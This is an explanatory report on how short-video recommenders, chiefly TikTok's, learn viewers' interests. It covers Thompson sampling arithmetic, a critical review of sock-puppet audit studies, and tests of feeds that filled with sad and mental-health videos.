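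A greedy system always picks the option with the best average so far. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, instead draws a random value for each option from the range of success rates that its record makes plausible, then picks the option with the highest draw. The range narrows as the record grows, so an option with a short record will sometimes get a high draw.

The simplest form of the method keeps two counts per topic, both starting at 1. Lingering on a video adds one to the first count, and skipping it adds one to the second. Suppose the woman on the bus has lingered on six of ten cooking videos and three of ten jokes, and has seen no sad videos. Her counts are 7 and 5 for cooking, 4 and 8 for jokes, and 1 and 1 for sad videos. The draws below are invented.

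| Slot | Cooking | Jokes | Sad videos | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | counts 7, 5; draw 0.61 | counts 4, 8; draw 0.29 | counts 1, 1; draw 0.74 | A sad video plays; she skips |
| 2 | counts 7, 5; draw 0.55 | counts 4, 8; draw 0.41 | counts 1, 2; draw 0.22 | A cooking video plays; she lingers |
| 3 | counts 8, 5; draw 0.58 | counts 4, 8; draw 0.35 | counts 1, 2; draw 0.66 | A sad video plays; she lingers |

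Before the first slot, a sad video had a 42% chance of drawing a higher number than a cooking video. The skip cut that chance to 19%, and the feed still tried the topic again two slots later.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses an example with three options to show how the method allocates its tests. The first option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A greedy system would play the first option practically forever. Thompson sampling plays the first 82% of the time and the third 18%. It almost never plays the second, because more tests of that option would reveal nothing useful.

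Starting both counts at 1 treats an untried option as having an even chance of success. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* that this is far too optimistic when most new items fail. They work at the gaming platform Roblox, where the options were thumbnail images for games. In a simulation with a deliberately weak new option, a more pessimistic starting guess produced 9.5% more successes overall. The same correction would apply to sad videos, since the average viewer in the worked example lingers on only 16% of them. But the feed would then also run fewer tests on the 2% of viewers who respond strongly to them.

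Zhao and colleagues also note that large systems often update their counts only every two to eight hours. At ten seconds a video, a viewer could watch 720 videos in the two hours before an update, so a feed that relied only on these updates could not adapt to her within one sitting.

At least one very large short-video service uses Thompson sampling to choose a thumbnail for each video. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes the system, which begins with guesses based on the images. According to the paper, exploration at that scale would be impractical without those guesses. TikTok has not published how its own feed explores.

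### The price of a quick answer

Suppose a recommender flagged every viewer who lingered on the first sad video. In the worked example, 20 of the 1,000 viewers are strong responders. Of these, 12 would linger on that video, but 147 of the other 980 viewers would too. More than nine in ten of the flagged viewers would therefore be false positives, or people without the trait.

Waiting for 90% would avoid most of these errors, but the company has little reason to wait. If the recommender's other videos hold the viewer 30% of the time, a sad video is more likely to hold her once the estimated probability that she is a strong responder passes one in three. For a strong responder, the estimate reaches that level after about six sad videos. But two-thirds of the viewers with an estimate of exactly one in three are ordinary. Showing them extra sad videos does the company little harm, because they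 will skip most of them and the estimate will fall again.

Rare traits are harder to identify. Evidence that raises the probability of a 2% trait to 90% raises the probability of a trait found in one person in 1,000 to only 31%. Testing for many traits at once also produces more false alarms. A viewer without a particular trait has at most a 1 in 441 chance of ever producing that much misleading evidence for it, but a feed that tests for 1,000 unrelated traits could still raise up to about two false alarms per person.

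Speed can also cause the opposite error of dropping a topic too early. A strong responder has a 16% chance of skipping the first two sad videos. With cooking's counts still at 7 and 5, Thompson sampling would then rank a sad video above cooking only about one time in ten. A greedy system might never show one again. Russo and colleagues simulated three options with success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, and found that a greedy system sometimes settled on a poor one. If the 70% option succeeds on its first two tries, its average stays above the other options' starting estimate of 50%, so the system never tries the better ones.

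A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps suggests that this happens in practice. In spring 2022, the app had 28 celebrities record clips urging viewers to go to sleep. It raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, and stopped for each user once they had received one clip. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

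Their explanation is that the app had been showing some people too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. Celebrity entertainment made up about 2% of recommendations. They think the campaign forced the app to test these people's interest, and the recommender adjusted to the result. Two findings support this. The feed afterwards shifted most towards topics that celebrity fans also tended to see, and use of live streams, which were not part of the campaign, stayed the same. But the researchers could not observe the recommender's learning directly, and some of the evidence is weak. Over the following eight weeks, the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9% and that of celebrity entertainment by only 0.6%. The researchers also expected the strongest effect among people who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content before the campaign, but the differences between groups were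 within the margin of error.

### When one evening counts as one observation

The worked example assumes that once the viewer's type is fixed, her reaction to one sad video is independent of her reaction to the next. Real viewing violates this assumption. Masood and colleagues found that about four of the five topics a person spent the most time on changed from one day to the next. The ten videos before a liked video also resembled it more than the ten after it, possibly because a run of similar videos makes people more inclined to like the next one. If so, part of the response comes from the sequence rather than from a lasting trait.

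Moods have a similar effect. Suppose that ordinary viewers have a low evening one day in 20, when they too linger on 60% of sad videos, and that they linger less on other days, so their overall average is still 15%. A new viewer lingers on five sad videos in a row in one evening. Under the independence assumption, the probability that she is a strong responder would be 95%. Allowing for low evenings reduces it to 29%, and further lingering that night cannot raise it. Data from other evenings is needed to tell whether the trait lasts.

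The feed, however, only has to predict how she will respond to the next video. After those five lingers, there is a 99% chance that she is currently lingering at the 60% rate, whether because of a lasting trait or a bad day. That can justify showing her another sad video long before anyone could tell which of the two is the cause.

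## How fast do feeds adapt in controlled tests, and to which signals?

By the arithmetic above, a recommender could need one hundred to several hundred videos before it has good evidence of one trait. Researchers can check such estimates against a real feed by giving a test account an interest and counting the videos shown before the feed changes. Harmless topics such as food, pets and gaming suit this best because they are common and TikTok has little reason to limit them under the safety rules it may apply to videos about self-harm or extreme dieting.

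### Pairs of accounts in 2021

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran pairs of accounts on TikTok's website between late June and mid-August 2021. Both accounts in a pair scrolled through the same number of videos, but only one did something extra, such as liking some videos or watching them for longer. If their feeds diverged faster than those of two accounts that only scrolled, the extra action was the likely cause.

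The idle pairs were necessary because TikTok's feed varies so much by itself. Even when both accounts only scrolled, 66% to 70% of the videos differed between their feeds.

Each test ran for about 20 sessions, two a day, most of them about 90 videos long. Boeker and Urman measured how much the feeds differed in each session and fitted a line to the results. The table shows how steeply that line rose.

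| What one account in the pair did | Average rise per session in the share of videos that differed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.59 points |
| Liked some videos | 0.92 points |
| Watched some videos for longer | 0.98 points |
| Followed creators | 1.59 points |

Following had the strongest effect, although each account followed only one creator every other session. Boeker and Urman point out that following is a conscious act, so viewers have some control over their feeds. They were more worried about watch time, because a viewer can withdraw a like or follow but cannot "unwatch" a video.

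The order of liking and watching is much less certain. The paper's abstract ranks liking second, but its conclusion ranks watching second. In the longer sessions, of about 150 videos, pairs in which one account liked videos grew apart by 0.88 points per session, compared with 1.01 points for idle pairs. Since the effect of liking disappeared in these longer sessions, it may be little more than noise.

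Consistency in what accounts lingered on made a clearer difference. Accounts that spent longer on videos about set topics diverged from their partners by 0.95 points per session, compared with 0.67 for accounts that spent longer on randomly chosen videos. This is expected, since random lingering gives a recommender no pattern to find.

### A null result from Finland

A few months later, in November 2021, Aarne (2022) ran the same kind of experiment from Finland for *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, using accounts with interests such as frisbee golf and school. The accounts played matching videos twice and skipped the rest, but did not receive clearly more of them than accounts with no interest or a different one.

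Aarne also tested whether TikTok gave more weight to likes or to watch time. Some accounts liked cooking videos and rewatched cleaning videos, while others did the reverse. Neither topic became noticeably more common, so the comparison was inconclusive.

The frisbee golf account may have had too little to react to, since it watched for less than an hour and came across only three matching videos. But the school account watched for 27 hours and rewatched 3.5% of its videos, probably more than 300 of them, which should have been ample evidence. Aarne thinks the most likely explanation is that TikTok had recently reduced personalisation. The accounts' unusual setup could also have mattered, since they used the website, often for hours at a time, and several shared an internet address.

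### The same tests, three and a half years later

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated many of Boeker and Urman's experiments in January and February 2025 (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The work took about nine person-months, partly because the published code lacked essential parts and TikTok had changed its website. They kept the paired design but gave each account four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. They also corrected a flaw in the earlier work, in which some accounts had watched the videos they were supposed to like for a smaller share of their length than the others.

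This time, watching for longer had the strongest effect and following came second. Liking helped only when the account kept to set topics.

The differences behind this ranking are small. Mosnar and colleagues counted two videos as similar if they shared a hashtag, then compared the first 125 videos in each pair of feeds with the last 125. The similarity between the two feeds fell by 2.06 percentage points when one account watched random videos for longer, and by 1.35 points when it watched videos on set topics for longer. Oddly, random choices separated the feeds more than consistent ones did, but with changes this small, that could easily be due to chance.

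Measuring personalization by view counts changes which signals appear strongest. A more personal feed should contain more niche videos, which have fewer views. In the tests where accounts liked videos or followed creators at random, average views per video fell by 67%, compared with 18% for their idle partners. Where accounts watched random videos for longer, average views fell by 2%, compared with 38% for their idle partners. By this measure, liking and following make a feed much more personal, while longer watching seems to make it less personal.

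Mosnar and colleagues also measured the share of videos that carried a hashtag from the account's list of interests. That share rose steadily for accounts that watched matching videos for longer. For accounts that liked matching videos, it fell at first and overtook the share for the watching accounts only at around 1,000 videos. Overall, about 36% of videos matched in both cases, near the lower end of the 30–50% that *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) had attributed to viewers' interests. Stopping a matching video before the end had little effect, playing it twice had only slightly more effect than playing it once, and playing it four times had a strong effect.

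#### Likes that may never have arrived

After the experiment, the researchers used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing histories were almost exactly right, but the likes and follows were missing for most of the accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people had used only through the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected.

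This undermines the new ranking. If the likes and follows never reached the recommender, watching may have ranked first because it was the only signal the recommender received. Following did have an effect on the website in 2021, so TikTok may have changed how the site handles these actions.

Bot detection also complicated the test. TikTok banned five of the accounts near the end and another 15 afterwards, and some of them could not complete all their sessions.

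#### Has the feed become more varied?

Mosnar and colleagues also report that two accounts behaving identically now receive feeds that are about 10% similar, down from 35% in the earlier study. They take this as a sign that TikTok's recommendations have become much more diverse.

The two percentages measure different things. The 35% is the share of identical videos that appeared in both feeds. The 10% is the average overlap in hashtags when each video in one feed is compared with each video in the other. Two feeds with many videos in common could still score low on that measure, because unrelated videos, such as a recipe and a football clip, rarely share hashtags. Mosnar and colleagues also found a similarity of 25% to 38% between American control accounts in their test of location. This comparison is therefore poor evidence that TikTok explores more than it used to, though it may well do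 so.

### The point at which a feed changes

Baumann and colleagues designed an experiment to identify when a feed begins to adapt, which none of the experiments above did. Between June and August 2024, they ran 42 accounts that appeared to be in the United States. Fourteen simulated an interest in gaming, 14 in food and 14 in both. Most played around 3,000 videos over about a week, in sessions of roughly 100 with breaks of 20 to 30 minutes between them.

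A language model classified each video as matching the account's interest or not, based on the video's description and hashtags. If the video matched, the account liked it, followed its creator and rewatched it one to three times. If not, the account skipped it after 5–10% of its length.

The researchers then wrote each account's history as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every matching video. Change-point detection, a standard statistical method, estimates where the average of such a string shifts. If four of an account's first 70 videos were about gaming and 30 of the next 70 were, the method would put the change at about video 70. It analyzes the history after the fact and needs a sizeable shift, so it could miss a slight earlier response.

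| Account's interest | Average number of videos before the change | Average share of matching videos over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 65.7 | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% |
| Gaming and food | 93.2 | 67.2% |

Most of the changes came within the first 200 videos, a result Baumann and colleagues also reported in the version *EPJ Data Science* published in February 2026. Gaming feeds also changed faster than food feeds once they started. Around the turning point, each further video raised the share of gaming by 0.9 percentage points on average, compared with 0.5 points for food. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming may be a narrower category that is easier for TikTok to classify, or that it may hold people's attention better.

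The study was meant to include neutral accounts for comparison, but TikTok detected and removed them. The baselines were instead each account's own feed before the change, and the other group's feeds (gaming videos in food accounts' feeds, and food videos in gaming accounts' feeds). Both are imperfect, because the recommender may already be responding before the change becomes detectable, and a feed full of recipes has less room for gaming than an ordinary one. But the increase is far too large for the choice of baseline to explain it. Food made up at most 3.6% of any gaming account's feed and at least 36.5% of any food account's.

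#### A steady mixture

To describe the feeds after they had changed, the researchers used a Markov model. It treats a feed as a sequence in which the chance of each kind of video depends only on the kind that came just before. In the gaming accounts' feeds, another gaming video followed a gaming video 68.4% of the time, and a gaming video followed something else 67% of the time. If g is the long-run share of gaming, then

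g = 0.684 × g + 0.67 × (1 − g),

which gives g ≈ 0.68. In other words, the model predicts that the feed will settle at about two-thirds gaming and one-third other topics.

The two probabilities are almost equal, so one gaming video barely affected the chance that the next would be about gaming. The feed was closer to a steady mix of subjects than to long runs on one subject. The chance of a food video was 56% after another food video and 49.7% after anything else, so food came in slightly longer runs.

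For the accounts with two interests, the model gives averages of 49% gaming, 18% food and 33% other topics, but individual feeds varied widely. One account received 1,774 videos, of which 1,438 were about food and 10 about gaming. Another got 91% gaming and 2% food. Both accounts followed the same rule and responded equally strongly to both topics. The recommender may have dropped one topic too early, as in the bandit examples.

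The date also seems to have mattered. Two gaming accounts that ran in early June had feeds that were 53% and 55% gaming, while two that started in late July reached 91% and 89%. Over the same period, the figures for food rose from 37% and 38% to 85% and 82%, then fell to about 65% in August. TikTok may have changed its recommender during the experiment, or the supply of videos may have changed. Either way, 67.4% is an average over one summer, and the figure could be different at another time.

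#### Less variety

Variety fell as the share of videos matching an account's interests rose. Baumann and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of different hashtags an account encountered by the total number of hashtags. Among gaming accounts, this ratio correlated at −0.92 with the share of gaming videos, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation was −0.80 for food accounts and −0.71 for accounts with both interests.

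Two gaming accounts each watched about 3,200 videos. In the feed that was 76% gaming, 28% of the hashtags were new to the account, compared with 16% in the feed that was 92% gaming. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because videos on one subject tend to use the same hashtags. The videos that matched an account's interest also tended to be longer and have fewer likes, which suggests that the feeds were moving away from broadly popular videos.

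Because the accounts rewatched and liked every matching video and followed its creator, the experiment cannot separate the effect of watch time from the effects of likes and follows. The accounts ran in a web browser, so if TikTok's website was already failing to register likes and follows in 2024, rewatching caused most of the adaptation. If the website did register them, the recommender received a much stronger and more consistent signal than most viewers give.

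### Tests in the phone app

Most people use TikTok on a phone, where likes do register. For *AutoLike* (2025), Le, Elmalaki and colleagues built a program that operates TikTok's Android app. They designed it to learn by trial and error which actions steer the feed most efficiently, but that would have required many thousands of videos. In their experiments, the program instead liked videos that a classifier judged to be on the chosen topic and skipped the rest. A control account only scrolled.

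By about the 100th video, the account that liked pets had received three times as many pet videos as the control. For sports, the ratio was two to one. The program then skipped everything for 50 videos, and both topics kept appearing at the same rate. Each experiment used one account, so the gap between pets and sports could be due to chance.

Le and colleagues also ran an account that liked anything sad, whatever the subject. Its feed was no sadder than the control's. Accounts that liked sad videos about a particular subject, such as cats, the weather or mental health, received 1.5 to 2 times as many matching videos as the control. For sad videos about mental health, the ratio was two at around the 125th video and three by the end.

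The researchers suspect that TikTok personalises by topic more than by mood. Classifier errors may also partly explain the result, because the classifier judged mood from the caption and transcribed sound, and was right about 78% of the time in a sample they checked. If the researchers are right, the worked example in the previous section made the recommender look too fast, because it treated sad videos as a single category. Breakups, bereavement and sick pets would each be a rarer topic, so the wait for each would be longer.

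Two other experiments found similar effects for everyday topics. *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) found that TikTok recommended increasingly similar videos to accounts interested in food or beauty care. Kaplan and colleagues searched for cooking videos and watched 25 of the results. They then only watched or skipped what the feed offered, and 44.5% of the next 200 videos were about cooking.

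### YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels

Researchers have run fewer tests of this kind on rival apps. The most relevant one for YouTube Shorts varied only watch time, though its topics were political. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, collected 1,000 starting videos for each of four subjects. A program followed the recommendations from each starting video for 50 videos without logging in, once watching every video for three seconds and once watching each for 3, 15 or 60 seconds depending on how relevant its title was.

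A language model scored each title from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (highly relevant). Adding up the average scores along a chain of 50 videos gives a total out of roughly 100.

| Subject | Three seconds on every video | Longer on relevant videos |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 8.10 | 15.92 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 6.82 | 8.45 |
| China in general | 5.14 | 12.88 |
| South China Sea dispute | 5.06 | 5.75 |

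The gap opened early in the chains, so Shorts can respond to watch time within 50 videos, even for someone not logged in. But the response was weak. Even the highest total, 15.92, averages only about 0.3 out of 2 per video. Dagtas and colleagues describe a "rapid narrowing of content diversity", which is hard to reconcile with feeds that were still mostly irrelevant to the subject.

Broad subjects gained far more than specific ones. The rarity of videos on specific subjects could explain this, because a program programmed to favor videos about the South China Sea has few chances to do so in 50 videos. The researchers did not control for trending videos or the time of day. The results also don't establish whether Shorts adapts more slowly than TikTok, since the TikTok experiments used persistent accounts, much longer histories and different topics.

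There is even less evidence on how fast Instagram Reels adapts. In *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, Xue, Nishimine and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,492 videos that Reels, TikTok and Shorts recommended to children and teenagers, but they studied the features of unsafe videos, not how fast the feeds adapted. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites an audit of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram by Eltaher and colleagues, in which harmful videos appeared sooner and more often on accounts with a stated age of 13 than on older users' accounts. That audit compared exposure to harmful content by age, so it does not show how quickly Reels adapts to an ordinary interest.

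### Counting in videos and counting in minutes

The TikTok experiments agree reasonably well on speed. When a topic is common and an account responds to it the same way every time, the feed usually changes noticeably within 200 videos, and sometimes within 100. Baumann and colleagues found this on the website, and Le and colleagues found it in the phone app. Aarne's accounts are the exception, so the result may depend on the date, the country or the details of the test.

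The evidence on which signals matter most is weaker. Watching and skipping can sustain strong personalisation on their own, at least after the initial search that Kaplan and colleagues used. It is unclear whether they work faster than liking or following, because none of these experiments compared watching or skipping, liking and following while confirming that TikTok had recorded them all.

People often describe the speed in minutes rather than videos, but the time depends on how quickly someone swipes. Baumann and colleagues equate 200 videos with about an hour and a half of browsing, or 27 seconds per video. The heavy users in the Washington Post's sample swiped about every ten seconds.

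| Point in Baumann and colleagues' experiment | Videos | At 27 seconds each | At 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change, gaming | 65.7 | 30 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Average change, gaming and food | 93.2 | 42 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Average change, food | 140 | 63 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Most changes complete or under way | 200 | 90 minutes | 33 minutes |

The same number of videos can therefore change a feed "within minutes" for a fast swiper but not for a slow one. The last column also assumes that this number doesn't depend on viewing speed, which nobody has tested. Someone who swipes every ten seconds may give the recommender less information per video than an account that plays its favourites several times.

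Breaks between sessions make elapsed time an even less useful measure of how fast a feed adapts, because they add time but no videos. They could also give the system a chance to retrain. The average food feed changed in the second session, after a break of 20 to 30 minutes. The average gaming feed changed during its account's first session, so the recommender did not need a break to respond.

The measured speed also depends on what counts as adapting. The change point marks the start of the increase. If the share of matching videos kept rising at the pace measured there, it would rise by 50 percentage points after about 55 more videos for gaming and 100 for food. A recommender that uses recent actions as input could respond with the next video, but an observer would struggle to notice. About one video in twelve on Kaplan and colleagues' baseline accounts was about cooking anyway, so a recipe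 that appears straight after a rewatched dumpling video may be a coincidence.

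## What were test accounts shown after they lingered on sad or anxious videos?

Journalists, campaigners and academics have run test accounts that linger on videos about sadness, depression and body anxiety. Some of their figures count every video on a sad topic, including breakup songs, advice from therapists and people describing a bad week. Others count only videos that someone judged harmful, such as a clip that romanticises suicide. A feed can be almost entirely sad and contain few harmful videos. Neither kind of figure measures how the videos affect people, because the test viewers were programs or researchers.

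### From one sad video to a feed of them

For its 2021 test, The Wall Street Journal gave each of its 100-plus accounts an invented date of birth, an internet address and a set of interests, such as yoga or forestry, according to *What Makes TikTok Tick*. The accounts showed the app these interests only by pausing on or rewatching videos with matching hashtags or images, according to 5Rights Foundation. TikTok identified many of the interests in less than two hours and some in less than 40 minutes.

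One account, kentucky_96, had sadness and depression as its interests. The technology site 9to5Mac retold its history from the Journal's video.

| Point in the feed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Video 15, under 3 minutes in | The account watched a 35-second video about losing people, twice |
| Video 38, about 4 minutes later | The app showed a breakup video with the hashtag "sad" |
| Videos 57 and 60 | The account watched one video about heartbreak and one about emotional pain |
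| About video 80, 15 minutes in | The app began to show more videos about relationships |
| After that | The account swiped past dating advice and videos about missing an ex, but lingered on depression and anxiety |
| Video 224, 36 minutes in | Videos about depression and mental health struggles outnumbered those about relationships and breakups |

From then on, 93% of the videos the account received were about sadness or depression.

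The account averaged under ten seconds per video, about the pace of a heavy user. In the Journal's test, one subject had overtaken another in the feed after 224 videos. The gaming and food feeds that Baumann and colleagues measured began to change sooner, after 66 to 140 videos on average, but those figures mark the start of a rise rather than the point where one subject had overtaken another.

The middle of the table shows why skipping matters. The first sad videos were mostly about breakups, so the app reasonably but wrongly began showing videos about relationships, and the account corrected this by skipping a few of them. Le and colleagues suspected that TikTok personalises by subject more than by mood. The results for kentucky_96 fit that idea, since its feed filled with mental health videos once the account had singled out that subject from several sad ones.

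The 93% figure counts videos by topic, so it presumably includes both a video of someone describing how she recovered from depression and one that made an unhappy teenager feel worse. It also comes from a single account.

TikTok replied that the bots' behaviour was not representative of real users. That is a fair objection to an account that kept watching videos on the same subject, though 9to5Mac notes that the feeds of bots with diverse interests also narrowed quickly. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*, the company challenged the Journal's methods but also said it had made several changes to users' control over the feed.

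Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a similar shift four years later, in a test where a person did the scrolling. It follows up Amnesty's 2023 report *Driven into the Darkness*, which found that TikTok could easily draw children who showed an interest in mental health into streams of depressive and suicidal content. For both reports, Amnesty worked with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute, an American group that studies online platforms.

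In July and August 2025, Amnesty set up three accounts in France, two female and one male, all registered as 13-year-olds. A researcher scrolled through each feed for three to four hours, in sessions of about an hour on different days. The researcher watched videos related to sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else.

All three accounts were shown sad or disillusioned videos in the first five minutes, before they had signalled any preference. Within 15 to 20 minutes, almost every video in all three feeds related to mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Measured in minutes, this was about twice as fast as for kentucky_96. Part of the difference may be that a researcher responding to anything about mental health has more videos to respond to than a program looking for sadness.

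These tests had no baseline account for comparison, and phrases such as "almost exclusively" and "up to half" are less precise than counts. Amnesty then ran a second set of tests with baselines and counts, and found a much lower share of sad videos.

### How the response grows with the amount watched

For the second set, researchers copied the viewing history of one of the hand-operated accounts to new ones, much as Kaplan and colleagues did with cooking. Levi Kaplan, who led that work, also assisted Amnesty. Each new account was again registered as a 13-year-old in France and ran on a real Android phone. A program played the first 150, 200, 250, 300 or 393 videos of the history, each for as long as the original account had watched it. After a 30-minute wait, the researchers collected the next 201 recommendations, eight at a time, without sending TikTok any more viewing data. They used 12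 accounts, two for each length of history and the rest as baselines that had watched only benign videos.

This design can show a dose-response relationship, in which a larger dose produces a larger effect. Here the dose is the share of the copied history made up of sad videos the account had watched, and the response is the share of sad videos among the two accounts' 402 recommendations.

| Sad videos watched, as a share of the copied history | Sad videos among the recommendations |
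|---|---|
| 4.9% | Almost 13% |
| 7.6% | 16% |

The recommendations became sadder as the number of sad videos in the history grew. The 4.9% figure is equivalent to between six and 17 sad videos, depending on the history. That range includes the 11 or 12 that were enough in the worked example above, although the example was about how soon a recommender could identify a trait with confidence, while Amnesty measured how the recommender behaved.

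The exact shape of the relationship is less certain. With 402 videos, a share of 13% or 16% has a margin of error of more than three percentage points, so the difference between the two rows could be due to chance. The histories with more sad videos also had more videos of every other kind, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the sad videos from the effect of a longer history. A cleaner test would keep the length fixed and change only the number of sad videos.

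Amnesty stresses that the feed showed accounts more than twice as much sad or anxious content as they had lingered on. The baseline accounts are a better comparison, because any recommender that notices an interest will show more of it than the viewer originally came across. The feed did the same for the cooking accounts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment.

The histories also contained surprisingly few sad videos. If up to half the videos in the original feeds were sad after 20 minutes, a history taken from one of those feeds should contain far more than 7.6%. Amnesty attributes part of the gap to original videos that had disappeared by the time of the copying, and to the possibility that a real phone sends TikTok more information than the automated setup did. The counting was also strict. A video in the history counted only if the account had played it for more than 1.75 times its length,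 and a recommendation counted as sad only if the reviewers agreed that it was. The share of videos a viewer would call sad probably lies between the loose estimate from the hand-operated accounts and the strict count from the copies.

#### The same searches, three ways of watching

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026), a larger experiment, varied how accounts watched videos. It ran 30 new accounts with American IP addresses from 1 to 7 January 2026 and recorded 8,727 videos. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for phrases that asked for help, such as "depression help". Each account made two searches and watched seven results from each for 10 to 15 seconds. It then scrolled through 40 videos a day in the For You feed without searching again.

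A language model, GPT-4o-mini, looked at a screenshot of each video while it played and decided whether it concerned mental health. That took about five seconds, so every video stayed on screen for around seven. What happened next depended on the group:

- Engaged accounts watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest.
- Avoidant accounts skipped mental health videos and watched the rest for another 25 seconds.
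- Passive accounts gave every video six to eight seconds, whatever it was about.

None of them liked a video or followed a creator. Five accounts followed each combination of search and viewing rule.

| Viewing rule | Mental health videos after a search expressing distress | Mental health videos after a search for help |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 45.3% | 45.4% |
| Passive | 20.2% | 16.3% |
| Avoidant | 12.6% | 10.9% |

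An extra 25 seconds on one kind of video or the other was therefore enough to separate the feeds by more than 30 percentage points. As with cooking, watch time alone could keep the subject in a feed after one day of searching. The engaged accounts' 45% is very close to the 44.5% cooking videos that Kaplan and colleagues found after a similar start. The two teams classified videos differently, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that TikTok was limiting mental health videos more than cooking videos.

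The gap opened mainly because the avoidant and passive accounts were shown less of this content over time. On a related measure, which counts sensitive content and reflects the searches, all the groups were at about 31–36% on the first day. The engaged accounts rose to about 42% by the seventh day. The avoidant accounts dropped sharply on the second day and then stayed at 8–12%, while the passive accounts settled at 15–19%.

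Jamie and colleagues take the remaining 8–12% as evidence that one search has a lasting effect on a feed, even when the viewer avoids the subject. Their classifier is too inaccurate to support this. They had a person label a random sample of 100 videos. The classifier had flagged every video that the person considered relevant to mental health, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were relevant. It was instructed to include a video when in doubt.

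The effect of these false alarms can be estimated. The model flagged 25.2% of all videos, and if 37% of the flags were wrong, then

0.252 × 0.37 ≈ 0.093,

so false alarms made up about 9% of all videos. Irrelevant videos made up about 84%, which means that the model flagged roughly

0.093 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.11,

or 11%, of the videos that had nothing to do with mental health. At that rate, a feed with no mental health content at all would score 11%, about what the avoidant accounts scored. The engaged accounts would still come out at about 39%.

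This correction is rough because it relies on 100 videos and one annotator, and it assumes that the model's false-alarm rate was the same in every feed. It leaves the difference between engaged and avoidant accounts intact but removes most of the evidence for a footprint. For this reason, Jamie and colleagues emphasize differences between groups. None of their accounts skipped the search, so they could not compare the avoidant feeds with those of new users who had never searched for anything.

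### Searching for help

A search for "depression help" gives the app information that watch time can't. Jamie and colleagues wanted to know whether the feed would respond differently to that search than to "why do I feel so lonely and empty?".

Accounts that had searched for help and accounts that had expressed distress received similar amounts of mental health content, as the two columns of the table show, but the mix differed somewhat. Among engaged accounts, those that had searched for help received more potentially supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful ones. Supportive videos were those with professional advice, evidence-based ways of coping or crisis resources.

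It is unclear how much protection this provides, because the paper gives two contradictory sets of figures for the share of harmful videos shown to the engaged accounts.

| What the share covers | After a search expressing distress | After a search for help |
|---|---|---|
| All videos, including search results | 27.2% | 17.8% |
| For You videos only | 41.9% | 42.9% |

The upper row suggests that asking for help cut the harmful share by about a third, while the lower row suggests that it made no difference. At least one row must be mislabelled or miscalculated, because search results were only about one video in 20, so leaving them out could not raise the share from 27.2% to 41.9%. The lower row is also hard to reconcile with the finding that the help-seeking accounts received more supportive than harmful material. If 42.9% of videos were harmful, almost none of the 45.4% that concerned mental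 health could have been supportive.

Jamie and colleagues conclude that TikTok treats searches expressing distress and searches for help as roughly equivalent signs of the same interest. They suggest that the two kinds of search lie close together in the system's embeddings, which is plausible because people who make one kind probably watch many of the same videos as people who make the other.

However, the experiment gave the feed little basis for telling the accounts apart. After the first day, all engaged accounts followed the same rule and lingered on anything about mental health, whether it came from a psychologist or from someone in despair. A real person looking for help might watch the psychologist and swipe past the person in despair. The accounts expressed different intentions for a few minutes and then behaved identically for a week, so their similar feeds are unsurprising. The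 result does show that one search for help did not trigger a lasting safeguard strong enough to override the viewing that followed, though it covers only two phrases of each kind.

### What the tests counted as harmful

In these tests, "harmful" describes very different kinds of videos. In Jamie and colleagues' study, it includes explicit or glorified self-harm, but also misinformation about treatment, symptom checklists for self-diagnosis, and "toxic positivity", an insistence on staying positive that dismisses real distress. Self-diagnosis and toxic positivity videos were the most common, while suicide and self-harm videos were slightly less common.

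The language model assigned these labels in a second, text-based pass, which was less reliable than the first. The second pass had an F1 score of 64.5% for potentially harmful videos and 64% for supportive ones. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that were correct with the share of videos that should have had the label and got it, and reaches 100% only if both do. The sample was too small to score suicide and self-harm separately.

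Loose labels make some alarming results almost inevitable. Jamie and colleagues report that in 98.5–100% of sessions, the account met at least one potentially harmful video within 40 videos. But if a classifier flags one video in ten, and flags fall independently, the chance of getting through 40 videos without one is

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5%,

so 98.5% of sessions would contain a flagged video. The avoidant accounts had a harmful rate of about 10%, some of it probably false alarms. A finding that almost every session contained a harmful video adds little to that average.

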